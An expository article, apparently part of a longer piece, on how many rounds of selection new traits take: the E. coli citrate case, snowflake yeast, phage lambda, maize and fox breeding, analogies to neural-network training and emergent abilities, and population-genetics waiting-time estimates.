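# How fast new traits arise under strong iterated selection in learned systems

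## What counts as a new trait, and how is its speed counted?

Iterated selection means repeatedly creating variants, testing them and keeping some. It happens in nature, and people use it to breed animals, train neural networks and search for better computer programs. It mostly improves something the system could already do. Occasionally it produces something the starting system could not do at all, and the number of rounds this takes varies enormously, even for a single trait.

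*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, normally cannot feed on citrate (a compound close to the acid in lemons) when oxygen is present. In an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 and ran for many years at Michigan State University, twelve populations live on a little glucose in a broth that also contains citrate. One of them began to use the citrate after about 31,000 generations, as Blount, Barrick and colleagues reported in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012). In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) kept their bacteria so short of other food that citrate users had a large advantage. The fastest citrate users appeared within 12 generations, in a different laboratory strain called K-12. The Michigan strain took five to eight weekly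 transfers in the runs they plot, or roughly 30 to 50 generations, and the mutants they sequenced carried the same class of mutation as the Michigan ones. The generation counts from the two experiments therefore differ by a factor of more than 600 for the same strain and trait.

### Variation, selection and search

Selection requires variation, meaning that individuals differ, and heredity, meaning that offspring resemble their parents. When inherited differences affect how many offspring individuals leave, the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Biologists write the strength of selection on a single mutation as *s*. If *s* = 0.05, carriers leave 5% more offspring per generation than individuals without the mutation.

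New variants come from mutation, a change in the DNA that offspring inherit. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed in 1943 that bacteria could become resistant to a virus before any exposure to it, as Lenski (2017) recounts in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* The virus then made the resistant cells common by killing the others. The wait for a new trait therefore has two parts, one for mutation and one for selection, and they follow different rules. Chance affects both. Random drift is the change in how common a variant is that comes purely from who happens to reproduce. It usually eliminates a helpful mutation before selection can do much, because the mutation starts out in one individual.

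In a fitness landscape, each point is one possible set of genes, neighbouring points are one mutation apart, and height represents reproductive success. Selection pushes a population uphill but not across a fitness valley, a stretch of intermediate states whose fitness is equal to or lower than the starting point's.

Neural-network training has a landscape too, though engineers usually draw it upside down. A network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters, and a quantity called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are. Gradient descent calculates which way the loss slopes for every parameter at once and takes a small step downhill:

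θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of data. Unlike a mutation, which occurs blindly and shows its effect only afterwards, a gradient step already contains information about which direction helps.

Reinforcement learning shares features with both. The system makes attempts, a reward scores them, and the update makes the well-rewarded attempts more probable. The variation comes from the attempts, so an action the system never tries earns no reward. Population search is closer to breeding because it keeps many candidate programs, agents or models, varies them and retains the best. The variation can be random edits or rewrites that a language model proposes.

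### Three kinds of novelty

People call at least three different outcomes of selection "new." One is a quantity pushed beyond its old range, as when a breeder selects for size and gets animals larger than any in the founding herd. Progress can start in the first round because the founders already differed in size. Geneticists call such differences standing variation.

A system can also gain a function by switching on or recombining something it already had. *E. coli* has always carried a gene for a protein that moves citrate into the cell, but the gene is silent when oxygen is present. In the citrate users, a DNA rearrangement put the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. The time needed to gain a function this way depends on one particular event, which may be common or extremely rare.

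The hardest kind of new trait is a function that needs several changes before any of it works. If a cell needs three enzymes to digest a new food, and having only one or two gives no benefit, selection does not favour the partial sets. They have to arise and persist for some other reason.

Real cases do not always fit under one heading. Citrate use was a silent function switched on, but Lenski points out that growing efficiently on citrate also took certain other mutations in the genetic background. Blount and colleagues consider citrate use a true novelty, a qualitatively new trait that opens up a new way of living, while Van Hofwegen and colleagues object that no new gene function evolved. I see no factual conflict here, because the first group defines novelty by what the organism can do and the second by where the parts came from.

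For measuring speed, the practical definition of a new trait is a capability or structure that a stated test does not detect in the starting system. Growth on citrate in air qualifies, wherever its parts came from, but larger body size in sheep does not, because it is more of a trait that sheep already had. One weakness of this definition is that a threshold on a quantity, such as "weighs over 100 kilograms", can make more of an old trait look like a new one.

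### Appearance, spread and refinement

Even with the test fixed, the time a new trait takes to arise can be measured to three different points. One is when the trait first appears in any individual. Another is when it has spread through the population or, in a model, when the model shows it reliably. The last is when later changes have refined it into something that works well.

In an invented population of a million cells, a single cell gains a weak ability to digest a new sugar in generation 400, with *s* = 0.05. If its descendants aren't lost by chance while they are still few, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. Carriers then go from one in a million to half the population in ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.05), or about 283 generations. In generation 2,000 a further mutation makes digestion efficient, and by generation 2,200 most cells have it. The trait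 can correctly be said to have taken 400 generations to first appear, 683 to reach half the population, or 2,200 to become efficient in most cells.

If *s* had been 0.005, the trait would still have appeared in generation 400, but it would have taken about 2,770 generations to spread to half the population. The sampling schedule can also make a trait's arrival look sudden. A laboratory that tests a hundred cells every 500 generations would almost certainly miss the trait at generation 500, when about one cell in 7,600 has it, and would find it in practically every cell at generation 1,000.

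*A New Step In Evolution* (Zimmer, 2008) reports that citrate users among the Michigan bacteria made up 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500, rose to 19% over the next thousand generations, nearly vanished by generation 33,000 and then took over within about another 120. This is why some sources date the trait to generation 31,000 and others to 33,000. The fast experiment also has two numbers, 12 generations for the earliest appearance and up to 100 for refinement. It would be a mistake to compare the 12 with the 33,000, because the 12 measures a first appearance and not a takeover.

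In a language model, when a trait first appears depends on how many attempts the tester samples. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average. A tester who takes 100 samples has about a 1% chance of seeing a success, and one who takes 50,000 has a better than 99% chance. The two would probably disagree about whether the model has the ability.

### What one round is

A round is one cycle of variation and selection. What this amounts to differs greatly from system to system.

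| System | One round | What varies in a round, and how many |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium (Michigan experiment) | One cell generation, on average about 3.6 hours | Millions to hundreds of millions of cells, with at least tens of thousands of new mutations |
| Bred animal | One generation: months in mice, years in cattle | The offspring the breeder measures, from dozens to many thousands |
| Network under SGD | One update of the parameters | One new version of the network, without rivals; a batch of examples supplies the slope |
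| Network under reinforcement learning | One update after a batch of scored attempts | One new version of the network, but often hundreds or thousands of attempts |
| Program search | One cycle of proposing, testing and retaining | From one new program to thousands |

The figures for the bacterium come from one experiment. Each day, the researchers move 1% of each population to fresh broth, where about five million cells multiply to about 500 million in 6.64 doublings (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). The mutation count is a minimum, calculated from Lenski's statement that each population has tested billions of mutations over 66,000 generations. The other rows give only rough sizes, and in most of them the experimenter can choose the number.

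Raw counts of rounds cannot be compared across rows, most obviously because the rows differ in how many variants each round produces. Suppose a useful change occurs once in a billion births. A flask that produces 500 million new cells a day should have it in about two days, or 13 generations. A herd with a thousand births per generation would wait about a million generations for the same change.

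Rounds of selection also differ in how much information they yield. Bacterial selection yields very little per cell, roughly whether the cell's line continued, while an SGD step uses a slope for every parameter. Ten thousand SGD steps are therefore not equivalent to ten thousand bacterial generations.

Rounds can also be a poor measure of opportunity within a single system. In some of Van Hofwegen and colleagues' flasks, citrate was the only food, and the bacteria dwindled for more than three weeks before citrate users began to multiply. Measured by population growth, the trait took no generations to arise, even though a large population had been under severe selection for weeks.

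The quoted speed usually comes from the run that succeeded. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the other eleven Michigan populations had evolved citrate use after 70,000 generations. Across the whole experiment, that is one success in about 800,000 population-generations, far more than the 31,000 generations the successful population took. Van Hofwegen and colleagues got the trait in six of twelve flasks of the same strain within nine weeks. A useful statement of speed includes the share of runs that succeeded, the test for the trait, the unit of time, the number of variants per round and the strength of selection. Comparisons are safest within one system, when only one of these conditions changes.

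### When the test makes a trait look sudden

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a system's accuracy on each step rises smoothly from 50% to 95%. If the test gives credit only when all ten steps are right, and errors on different steps are independent, the score is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power. The score is 0.1% when per-step accuracy is 50%, under 3% at 70%, about 11% at 80%, and 60% at 95%. On a hundred-question exam, the early scores would look like zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

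A dispute about language models depended on this arithmetic. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear only in large models. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the small models. They compared models of different sizes and did not count rounds of training, but people often read their work as evidence that training produces abilities abruptly.

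Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly right answer. When they replotted the results with measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth. They allowed that some jumps might be genuine. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this concession and reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures.

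The reply was right about many cases but too sweeping. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where scores still jump under other metrics. It also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as a jump. For example, four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5 (the total gain of 85 points divided by the median gain of 10 between successive models). That is below their cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump.

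*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) provides more direct evidence. It scored checkpoints saved during training on two multiple-choice exams, using one all-or-nothing measure, accuracy, and two continuous ones, the probability the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only once the loss on the training text had dropped below a certain level. This is good evidence against a pure scoring artefact, but weaker evidence of speed, because loss falls more and more slowly during training and a sharp bend on a plot against loss may still stretch over many SGD steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps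 and not others. It leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change of mechanism.

According to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that extra training on a task can bring out abilities that smaller models have but do not show when simply prompted. Such an ability counts as a new trait of the larger model if the test is plain prompting, but a test that allows a little extra training would also find it in the smaller model.

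Chance differences between runs also cause some of the confusion. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that learned addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous error measure, the worst loss on any single symbol of the answer, the runs fell into separate good and bad clusters, with few in between. Average performance over many such runs could rise smoothly with network size simply because more runs land in the good cluster. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten runs at each of several sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, and recorded when the right answer first became the model's top prediction. The same ability appeared at different points in different runs, earlier on average in the larger models, and some of the smallest models never learned a simple repetition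 task.

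## How many generations have new traits taken in living populations?

Lenski's group freezes a sample of each Michigan population every 500 generations. The researchers can search old samples for the first bacteria that used citrate, and they can thaw an ancestor and let it evolve again. Few traits that evolved this slowly have left so complete a record. The record suggests that the 31,000 generations before citrate use appeared were only partly a wait for a rare mutation.

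### Citrate use under daily transfer

All twelve populations descend from one strain that reproduces asexually, so a cell can combine two mutations only if both arise in its own line of descent. The broth holds 139 micromoles of glucose per litre and 1,700 of citrate. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate offers about twelve times as much carbon as the glucose the bacteria live on. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) recount in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the 1950 recipe included so much citrate because it made penicillin more lethal in a screening method, and later laboratories kept the recipe. After using up the glucose, the bacteria sit idle for 16 to 18 hours until the next transfer. A cell that could eat citrate could keep feeding during that time without competition.

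Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used the long delay to test historical contingency, the idea that what evolves late depends on earlier accidents. If citrate use needed only one very rare mutation, it should be about equally likely to evolve at any time. If earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve, bacteria from late samples should produce it more often than bacteria from early ones.

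The group thawed 270 clones (pure cultures, each grown from a single cell) and let them evolve again. Blount and colleagues report that thirteen of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later, produced citrate users. The ancestor never produced any, which puts its rate below about 3.6 per ten trillion cell generations. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three coexisting lineages, and the successful clones were concentrated in the one that later evolved citrate use in the main experiment. In that lineage, 8 of 37 tested clones produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two. The numbers are small, but chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large.

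Blount and colleagues divide the history into potentiation (mutations that make the trait accessible), actualization (the mutation that first produces it) and refinement (mutations that make it work well). Actualization is the easiest to study because a single change in the DNA caused it. This change duplicated a segment of 2,933 DNA letters and placed the copy next to the original. The segment contains *citT*, the normally silent transporter gene, and one copy sits behind the promoter (the switch that starts a gene being read) of *rnk*, a neighbouring gene that is active in oxygen.

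To check that the duplication was responsible, the researchers inserted the *rnk* promoter in front of *citT* in a clone from the successful lineage. The clone gained a weak ability to use citrate. It took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, which is longer than daily transfer allows. Even so, it had an advantage of about 1% over its unmodified parent. The researchers also isolated 13 descendants of a citrate user that could no longer use citrate themselves, and all 13 had lost the duplication.

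The citrate users from the replays had gained the trait through several kinds of mutation. Eight had duplications like the original one, though no two had the same boundaries, and six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted near *citT* that carried its own promoter. Others had a large inversion or a deletion. This variety makes it unlikely that earlier evolution had mainly made one particular stretch of DNA prone to breaking and rejoining. It fits better with epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on which others the cell carries. To test this directly, Blount and colleagues put many copies of the new promoter and *citT* into the ancestor and into clones from all three lineages. The ancestor and the clones from the two unsuccessful lineages grew poorly and erratically on citrate, while the clone from the successful lineage grew well.

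Refinement took roughly another 1,500 generations. CitT brings in a citrate molecule, which has six carbon atoms, in exchange for a smaller molecule such as succinate, which has four. A cell with only the *citT* duplication therefore loses most of the carbon it gains. Blount and colleagues at first attributed the population's growth to extra copies of the duplicated segment, which reached nine in one clone. They had noticed a mutation near *dctA*, the gene for a transporter that brings succinate back in, but discounted it because a clone without the mutation grew better on citrate.

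Quandt, Deatherage and colleagues revised that judgement in *Recursive genomewide recombination and sequencing reveals a key refinement step* (2013). They repeatedly crossed an evolved citrate user with the ancestor and kept the offspring that could still grow on citrate, which removed mutations the trait did not need. Early citrate users carry more than 70 mutations besides the *citT* duplication, according to *Genetic and biochemical dissection of complex evolved traits in bacteria*. The *dctA* mutation proved to be the one that greatly strengthened the trait. The *citT* duplication and the *dctA* mutation alone give a reconstructed strain full use of citrate.

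### Why two mutations took so long

If two mutations are enough, the ancestor was already close to the finished trait in 1988. Leon and colleagues tested how the *citT* mutation would have affected fitness at different times. They inserted a single copy of *citT* with its new promoter into the ancestor and into 23 clones frozen during the experiment, then competed each modified strain against a matching strain without it.

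In the ancestor, the new arrangement raised fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest difference the method can detect, so the evidence that it helped is weak. The pooled estimate for the ancestor and two other early clones was a 1.7% gain. In clones from the successful line between generations 10,000 and 20,000, the arrangement reduced fitness by 5.4%. It made little difference around generations 25,000 to 27,000, and by generation 29,000 it raised fitness by 2.4%. Some clones from side branches lost more than 20%. Growth measurements on two of these showed that they lost fitness because the modified cells took much longer to start growing after each transfer.

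Even when the step was beneficial early on, it faced strong clonal interference, in which beneficial mutations in different asexual lineages compete and most are lost. The ancestor was poorly adapted to low glucose, and many mutations could improve it. The fitness curves Leon and colleagues use imply that a typical successful mutation in the first thousand generations added around 4 or 5% to fitness, measured against the ancestor. By generation 29,000 the typical gain had fallen to around 1%. A weak citrate user would therefore have lost to its rivals at the start but could have competed with them later.

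This account explains why the trait could arise late even if its mutation was available early. At first, the initial step toward citrate use gave too small a benefit to outcompete other mutations. It then became harmful, and only near generation 29,000 was it one of the better mutations still available. While it was harmful, a fitness valley separated the population from full citrate use. That valley seems not to have existed at the start, and selection for growth on glucose created it.

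Nobody has fully identified the mutations that opened and closed the route. Leon and colleagues suggest that a mutation in *nadR*, a gene that limits production of a molecule central to metabolism, may have made citrate use harmful. Mutations in that gene spread in all twelve populations, so the other eleven may have become stuck in the same way. There is better evidence that a mutation in *gltA*, the gene for the enzyme citrate synthase, helped reopen the route. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, found that this mutation helped the bacteria use acetate, a waste product they release while eating glucose. It also helped weak citrate users survive. Removing it from the earliest known citrate user makes the *citT* duplication strongly harmful.

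Once the bacteria could use citrate fully, that mutation became a burden. New mutations then appeared in *gltA* that lowered the enzyme's activity. At least eight of them reached 5% of the population at some point, and one had taken over by generation 38,000. Adjustment may continue far longer. When Blount and colleagues let citrate users evolve for another 2,500 generations, some of them with citrate as their only food, they still found many dying cells, and some populations even appeared to decline in fitness. Besides two new mutations, the trait relies on many genes that were already present. *Probing the deep genetic basis of a novel trait in Escherichia coli* (Jagdish, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports a preliminary screen that identified 111 genes the trait may need.

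### The dispute over direct selection

Van Hofwegen and colleagues doubted that the history mattered. They either transferred their bacteria weekly instead of daily, so that citrate was the only substantial food for most of each week, or supplied only citrate from the start. They isolated 46 independent citrate users. With weekly transfers, all but one of the early K-12 mutants emerged within 30 generations, the fastest in the 12 generations already mentioned. Bacteria that lacked *citT* never gained the trait, and bacteria that lacked *dctA* gained it once, after 134 days.

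They conclude that the rarity of the Michigan mutant was "an artifact of the experimental conditions and not a unique evolutionary event". Their explanation starts with gene amplification, the accidental copying of a stretch of DNA, which is among the most common mutations in bacteria. Extra copies of *citT* let a little citrate into the cell. During long starvation, cells with extra copies multiply, and as both the cells and the copies increase, so does the chance that one copy ends up behind a working promoter. Under daily transfer, fresh glucose arrives before the benefit has built up, and these cells die out because the extra copies are a burden.

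The critics also point to the founding strain. The Michigan bacteria are *E. coli* B, which has a five-letter deletion in *dcuS*, a gene that normally helps switch on *dctA*. K-12 has a working *dcuS* and needs no separate mutation to recover succinate. At the Michigan broth's lower citrate concentration, citrate users arose in nine weeks in 15 of 16 flasks of K-12, 4 of 12 flasks of another B strain, and, as already mentioned, 6 of 12 flasks of the Michigan strain. The researchers did not continue the B cultures to refinement, so the earlier figure of up to 100 generations for a refined trait applies only to K-12.

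Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, go further and argue that all twelve flasks would probably have gained the trait rapidly if Lenski had started with K-12. They also estimate that the chance of one cell acquiring both changes is about 1 in 10¹⁴, multiplying about 1 in 100,000 for *citT* by about 1 in a billion for *dctA*. They say roughly 10¹⁴ cells had lived by generation 33,000, and infer that no preparatory mutations were needed.

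That calculation is weak evidence. It treats the two changes as simultaneous, but in the Michigan population the *citT* duplication came first, and descendants of the cell that carried it acquired the *dctA* mutation later. The number of descendants, and so the number of chances for the second mutation, depended on whether the duplication helped or harmed them in the meantime. The product would also be the same at generation 2,000 as at generation 30,000, which does not fit the replays or the changing value of the *citT* step.

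The broader point about conditions is much stronger, and Lenski's collaborators accept a good part of it. Leon and colleagues agree that starvation makes the first step valuable in any genetic background, because a slow start is no disadvantage when competitors cannot grow at all. Starvation also removes competition from mutations that improve growth on glucose. But because the trait brings different benefits under daily transfer, success under starvation cannot show that earlier mutations were irrelevant there.

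Repairing *dcuS* in the Michigan strain and restarting the daily transfers would help separate the causes of the delay. Van Hofwegen and colleagues predict that citrate use might then evolve sooner and repeatedly. Leon and colleagues' account seems to imply the same, since a *citT* mutation that gave strong growth at once would no longer have to survive as a weak trait. Faster evolution would show that the *dcuS* defect caused much of the delay. It would not show whether the particular mutations that preceded citrate use in the original strain also mattered, though there is good evidence that they did.

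### Yeast that grow in clusters

Brewer's yeast normally lives as single cells. In 2012 William Ratcliff, Michael Travisano and colleagues reported growing it in liquid. Once a day, they let the cells settle and moved only the lowest part of the liquid to a fresh tube. Clusters of cells sink faster than single cells, so mutants that formed them had a large advantage. Clusters took over all ten populations within 60 daily transfers, and in the fastest case they appeared within about 7 days.

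The researchers call the result snowflake yeast because of its branching shape. A new yeast cell grows as a bud on its mother and normally separates when it is complete. In snowflake yeast, it stays attached and produces buds of its own, forming a branching body. Ratcliff and colleagues later traced this to a single gene, *ACE2*, whose product switches on the genes for separation. Disabling *ACE2* is enough to produce the snowflake form. Many different mutations can disable a gene, which helps explain why the structure appeared so quickly and reliably.

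Large clusters took much longer to evolve. As a snowflake grows, its cells press against one another until a connection breaks and the cluster splits. Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues continued selecting for size in fifteen populations, five without oxygen and ten that used oxygen in one of two ways. Their 2023 report covers 600 daily transfers, about 3,000 generations. After 400 to 600 transfers, the populations without oxygen had clusters visible to the naked eye, about 20,000 times larger than the first snowflakes and 10,000 times tougher. In the populations that used oxygen, clusters grew only about sixfold and stayed microscopic. Oxygen reaches only the outer cells of a large cluster, so being large is a disadvantage for yeast that depend on oxygen.

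Three physical changes made the large clusters possible. The cells became longer, which gave them more room and reduced the pressure at their connections. The connections also became stronger. Eventually the long branches grew around each other and became entangled, so a cluster held together even after many connections had broken. Longer cells allowed somewhat larger clusters even before the branches became entangled, so selection could favor the intermediate stages. All five populations without oxygen reached visible size.

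Kai Tong, Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues reported in 2025 that an early doubling of the genome had helped yeast evolve visible clusters. The experiment ran for nearly 5,000 generations, and yeast with twice the normal amount of DNA arose within the first 50 days, or roughly 250 generations. They persisted in ten populations for the next 950 days. Laboratory yeast usually loses extra chromosome sets, but selection preserved them here because cells with doubled genomes are larger and longer and so form larger clusters. The extra sets also made it easier to gain or lose individual chromosomes, and some of those changes contributed to the visible clusters.

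Another 2025 report, by Nishant Narayanasamy and colleagues, examined how cells deep inside a visible cluster obtain food. The cluster's metabolism changes the density of the surrounding liquid, which creates currents that carry nutrients through the branches. This nutrient transport follows from the cluster's size, its open structure and the chemistry its cells already had. It appears to need no separate mutations for pumping, so counting mutations would miss it.

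### A virus that changed its point of entry

Phage lambda is a virus that normally infects *E. coli* by attaching to LamB, a protein on the cell's surface, and injecting its DNA. In a 2012 study, Justin Meyer, Lenski and colleagues grew the virus together with bacteria in 96 separate populations. The bacteria evolved to make much less LamB. In 24 of the populations, the virus evolved to enter through a different surface protein, OmpF, within about three weeks of daily transfers.

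The ability to use OmpF required four mutations in the gene for J, the viral protein that recognizes the host, and viruses with only three of them lacked it. The early mutations improved infection through LamB, and this advantage mattered more as LamB became scarce. Selection for better use of LamB therefore brought the virus within one mutation of using OmpF. If the first three mutations had been useless on their own, a quarter of the populations would probably not have accumulated all four in a few weeks.

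The other 72 populations failed partly because of the state of their bacteria, which strongly affected the result when Meyer and colleagues studied evolution with altered hosts. The virus gained the ability to use the new receptor only after the host had reduced its LamB, which created strong pressure to improve attachment. Certain other bacterial mutations prevented this gain. For example, some bacteria had altered an inner-membrane transporter that lambda's DNA has to pass through, so attaching to a new receptor was of little use to the virus.

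Lambda needed four mutations and took weeks, while the Michigan bacteria needed two for full citrate use and took 33,000 generations, so the number of mutations alone is a poor predictor of the waiting time. Lambda had large populations, and changes in its host kept making the intermediate mutations more beneficial. In the bacteria, the first mutation was usually less beneficial than the alternatives.

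### Breeding from existing differences

Animal and plant breeders work with much smaller populations and rely mostly on standing variation instead of new mutations. The standard formula for their rate of progress is the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the average of the chosen parents lies above the average of their whole generation. The response, R, is how far the average of their offspring lies above that same generation's average. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from the additive effects of genes, the part that offspring reliably inherit. If h² is 1, offspring match the average of their parents apart from chance, and if it is 0, selection does not change the average.

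For a trait that follows a bell curve, S depends on the fraction of animals the breeder keeps. Keeping the top 5% gives parents that lie on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, a number called the selection intensity. With a heritability of 0.35,

R = 0.35 × 2.06 ≈ 0.72 standard deviations per generation.

Suppose a breeder wants animals at least 4 standard deviations above the original mean. About 1 animal in 32,000 in the founding population is that extreme, so a herd of a few hundred would almost certainly have none. After one generation of selection, the frequency is about 1 in 1,900. If heritability and the amount of variation stay constant, five generations of selection raise the mean by 3.6 standard deviations without any new mutations, and about a third of the animals then exceed the threshold.

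Sexual reproduction makes this possible by combining variants that began in different animals. If 50 genes affect size, each present in two copies, and the large and small versions are equally common, an average animal has 50 large versions out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The largest possible animal has all 100, which puts its genetic value 10 standard deviations above the mean. The herd already contains all the variants needed to produce this animal, but the chance that an unselected animal has them all is about 1 in 10³⁰, so in practice it would never appear without selection.

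The longest-running demonstration is a maize experiment that Cyril Hopkins started at the University of Illinois in 1896 with 163 ears of one variety. Each generation, the breeders planted seed from the ears that were highest or lowest in oil or protein. After about 100 generations, the high-oil line had risen from under 5% oil to around 20%, and the high-protein line from about 11% protein to more than 25%. When breeders reversed selection in some plants after 48 generations, they responded promptly, so decades of selection had not used up the genetic differences.

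In 2004 Cathy Laurie and colleagues crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines and found about 50 regions of the genome that affected oil content, most with small effects. Many small effects explain the steady progress much better than a series of rare major mutations would. New mutations probably contributed over a century, but the early response was too fast to depend on them. By the definition used here, 20% oil is mostly an increase in a trait the maize already had, even though it is far outside the original range.

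The Russian farm foxes are harder to classify. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described the results in 1999. The team normally bred from no more than 5% of males and about 20% of females, and estimated that about 35% of the variation in the foxes' reaction to people was genetic. Averaged over the two sexes, those fractions give a selection intensity of about 1.7, so the breeder's equation predicts a change of around 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

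By the sixth generation, some fox pups sought human contact, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and the team created an "elite" category for them. Elite pups made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the time of Trut's report, after some 30 to 35 generations. Some foxes also developed floppy ears, white patches and curled tails, although nobody had selected for these traits. Many biologists took this as evidence that selection for tameness alone produces a set of traits common in domestic animals.

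Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged that interpretation in 2019. They traced the founders to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, and showed that friendly and white-spotted animals lived there long before Belyaev began. Counting generations from 1959 therefore leaves out several decades of breeding in captivity, and some of the supposed new traits may have been present at low frequency in the founders. This seriously weakens the claim that ears and spots arose from selection on behaviour. It weakens the figures for tameness less, because foxes from an unselected line on the same farm did not become comparably friendly.

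If Lord and colleagues are right about the founders, the foxes are another example of standing variation. Standing variation explains why breeding gives fairly predictable results and why a modest population is enough, but it cannot supply a variant that no founder had. If the animals in a herd have no genetic differences for some trait, its heritability is zero, and the response to selection, R, stays at zero until a mutation appears, however strictly the breeder selects.

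The table compares the cases and lists the weak and full forms of the bacterial trait separately. The mutation counts for the slow bacterial case are minimums because the preparatory mutations are only partly known. In maize and foxes, selection acted mostly on variants already present, so the last column gives what is known about the genes involved.

| Trait | System and selection | Rounds | Share of replicates | Mutations |
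|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak citrate use | *E. coli* B, daily transfer | About 31,000 generations | 1 of 12 | *citT* duplication, after at least two preparatory mutations |
| Full citrate use | Same population | About 33,000 generations | 1 of 12 | The above plus a *dctA* mutation |
| Citrate use | *E. coli* K-12, weekly transfer | 12 generations at the fastest; refined within 100 | 15 of 16 flasks in nine weeks, at low citrate | Promoter capture and extra copies of *citT* and *dctA* in the sequenced refined mutants |
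| Weak citrate use | Michigan strain, weekly transfer | Roughly 30 to 50 generations in the plotted runs | 6 of 12 flasks in nine weeks | Not sequenced to the same extent |
| Multicellular clusters | Yeast, daily settling | 7 to 60 daily transfers | 10 of 10 | One gene disabled |
| Clusters visible to the eye | Snowflake yeast, selection for size | 400 to 600 daily transfers, or 2,000 to 3,000 generations | 5 of 5 without oxygen, 0 of 10 with it | Many, including a genome doubling |
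| Entry through OmpF | Phage lambda, with evolving bacteria | About three weeks of daily transfers | 24 of 96 | Four in one gene |
| About 20% oil in the kernel | Maize, selected for oil | About 100 generations | One main line | About 50 genome regions, mostly standing variation |
| "Elite" tameness | Silver foxes | 6 generations to the first cases, 30 to 35 to a large majority | One main line | Unknown, probably many standing variants |

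## Why are some new traits a few generations away and others out of reach?

The early steps toward a new trait were helpful in phage lambda, but in the Michigan bacteria they were usually less helpful than competing mutations. Population genetics can estimate how much this difference changes the average wait for a trait. The wait depends on the population size N, the chance U that a birth produces one particular mutation, the advantage s of the finished trait, and the effect of each intermediate state. The examples below use an asexual population with N = 1,000,000, U = 1 in 100 million and s = 0.05.

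### One mutation

The population produces N·U = 0.01 new mutants per generation, or one every 100 generations. Most of their lines soon die out. A carrier with a 5% advantage leaves 1.05 offspring on average, and if the number varies at random around that average, about 35% of carriers leave none at all. The chance that a carrier's line survives this early danger is roughly 2s, or 10% here. The average wait for a mutant whose line survives is therefore

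1 / (N·U·2s) = 1 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 generations.

The mutation then takes about 280 more generations to reach half the population. The formula applies when s is small but well above 1/N, because drift overwhelms weaker advantages, and when successful mutants are rare enough for one to spread before the next arises. Under these conditions, making the population ten times larger cuts the wait for a successful mutant to a tenth.

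### Two mutations when the first does not help

Suppose the trait needs mutation A and then mutation B, and A alone has no effect. A cell with A can leave descendants, and any of them can acquire B later. Biologists call this process stochastic tunnelling because the double mutant can take over without A ever having been common. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak studied it in the development of cancer in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (2004). If both mutations had to happen in the same birth, as Minnich and Hovde's estimate for citrate use implied, the average wait would be 1 / (N·U·U·2s), or 100 billion generations.

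Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, explain the rate as follows. A line of cells carrying a neutral mutation usually disappears within a few generations. The chance that it lasts T generations is about 1/T, and if it does, it grows to about T cells. Over its lifetime, B therefore has about T² opportunities to occur, each with a chance of about U·s that B occurs and survives. This becomes likely when T²·U·s reaches 1, so T must be about 1/√(U·s), or 45,000 generations. Only about one line in 45,000 lasts that long, and a new line starts every 100 generations, so the wait is about 4.5 million generations.

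If A is harmful, its line rarely gets that far. A mutation that reduces fitness by a fraction d behaves like a neutral one while its line is small, but selection stops the line from growing much beyond 1/d cells. If d is 1%, the line reaches at most about 100 cells for about 100 generations, which gives B about 10,000 opportunities to arise, compared with about two billion in a successful neutral line. The probability that a harmful line succeeds is the chance that it reaches its maximum size (d) times the number of opportunities (1/d²) times U·s, which comes to U·s/d.

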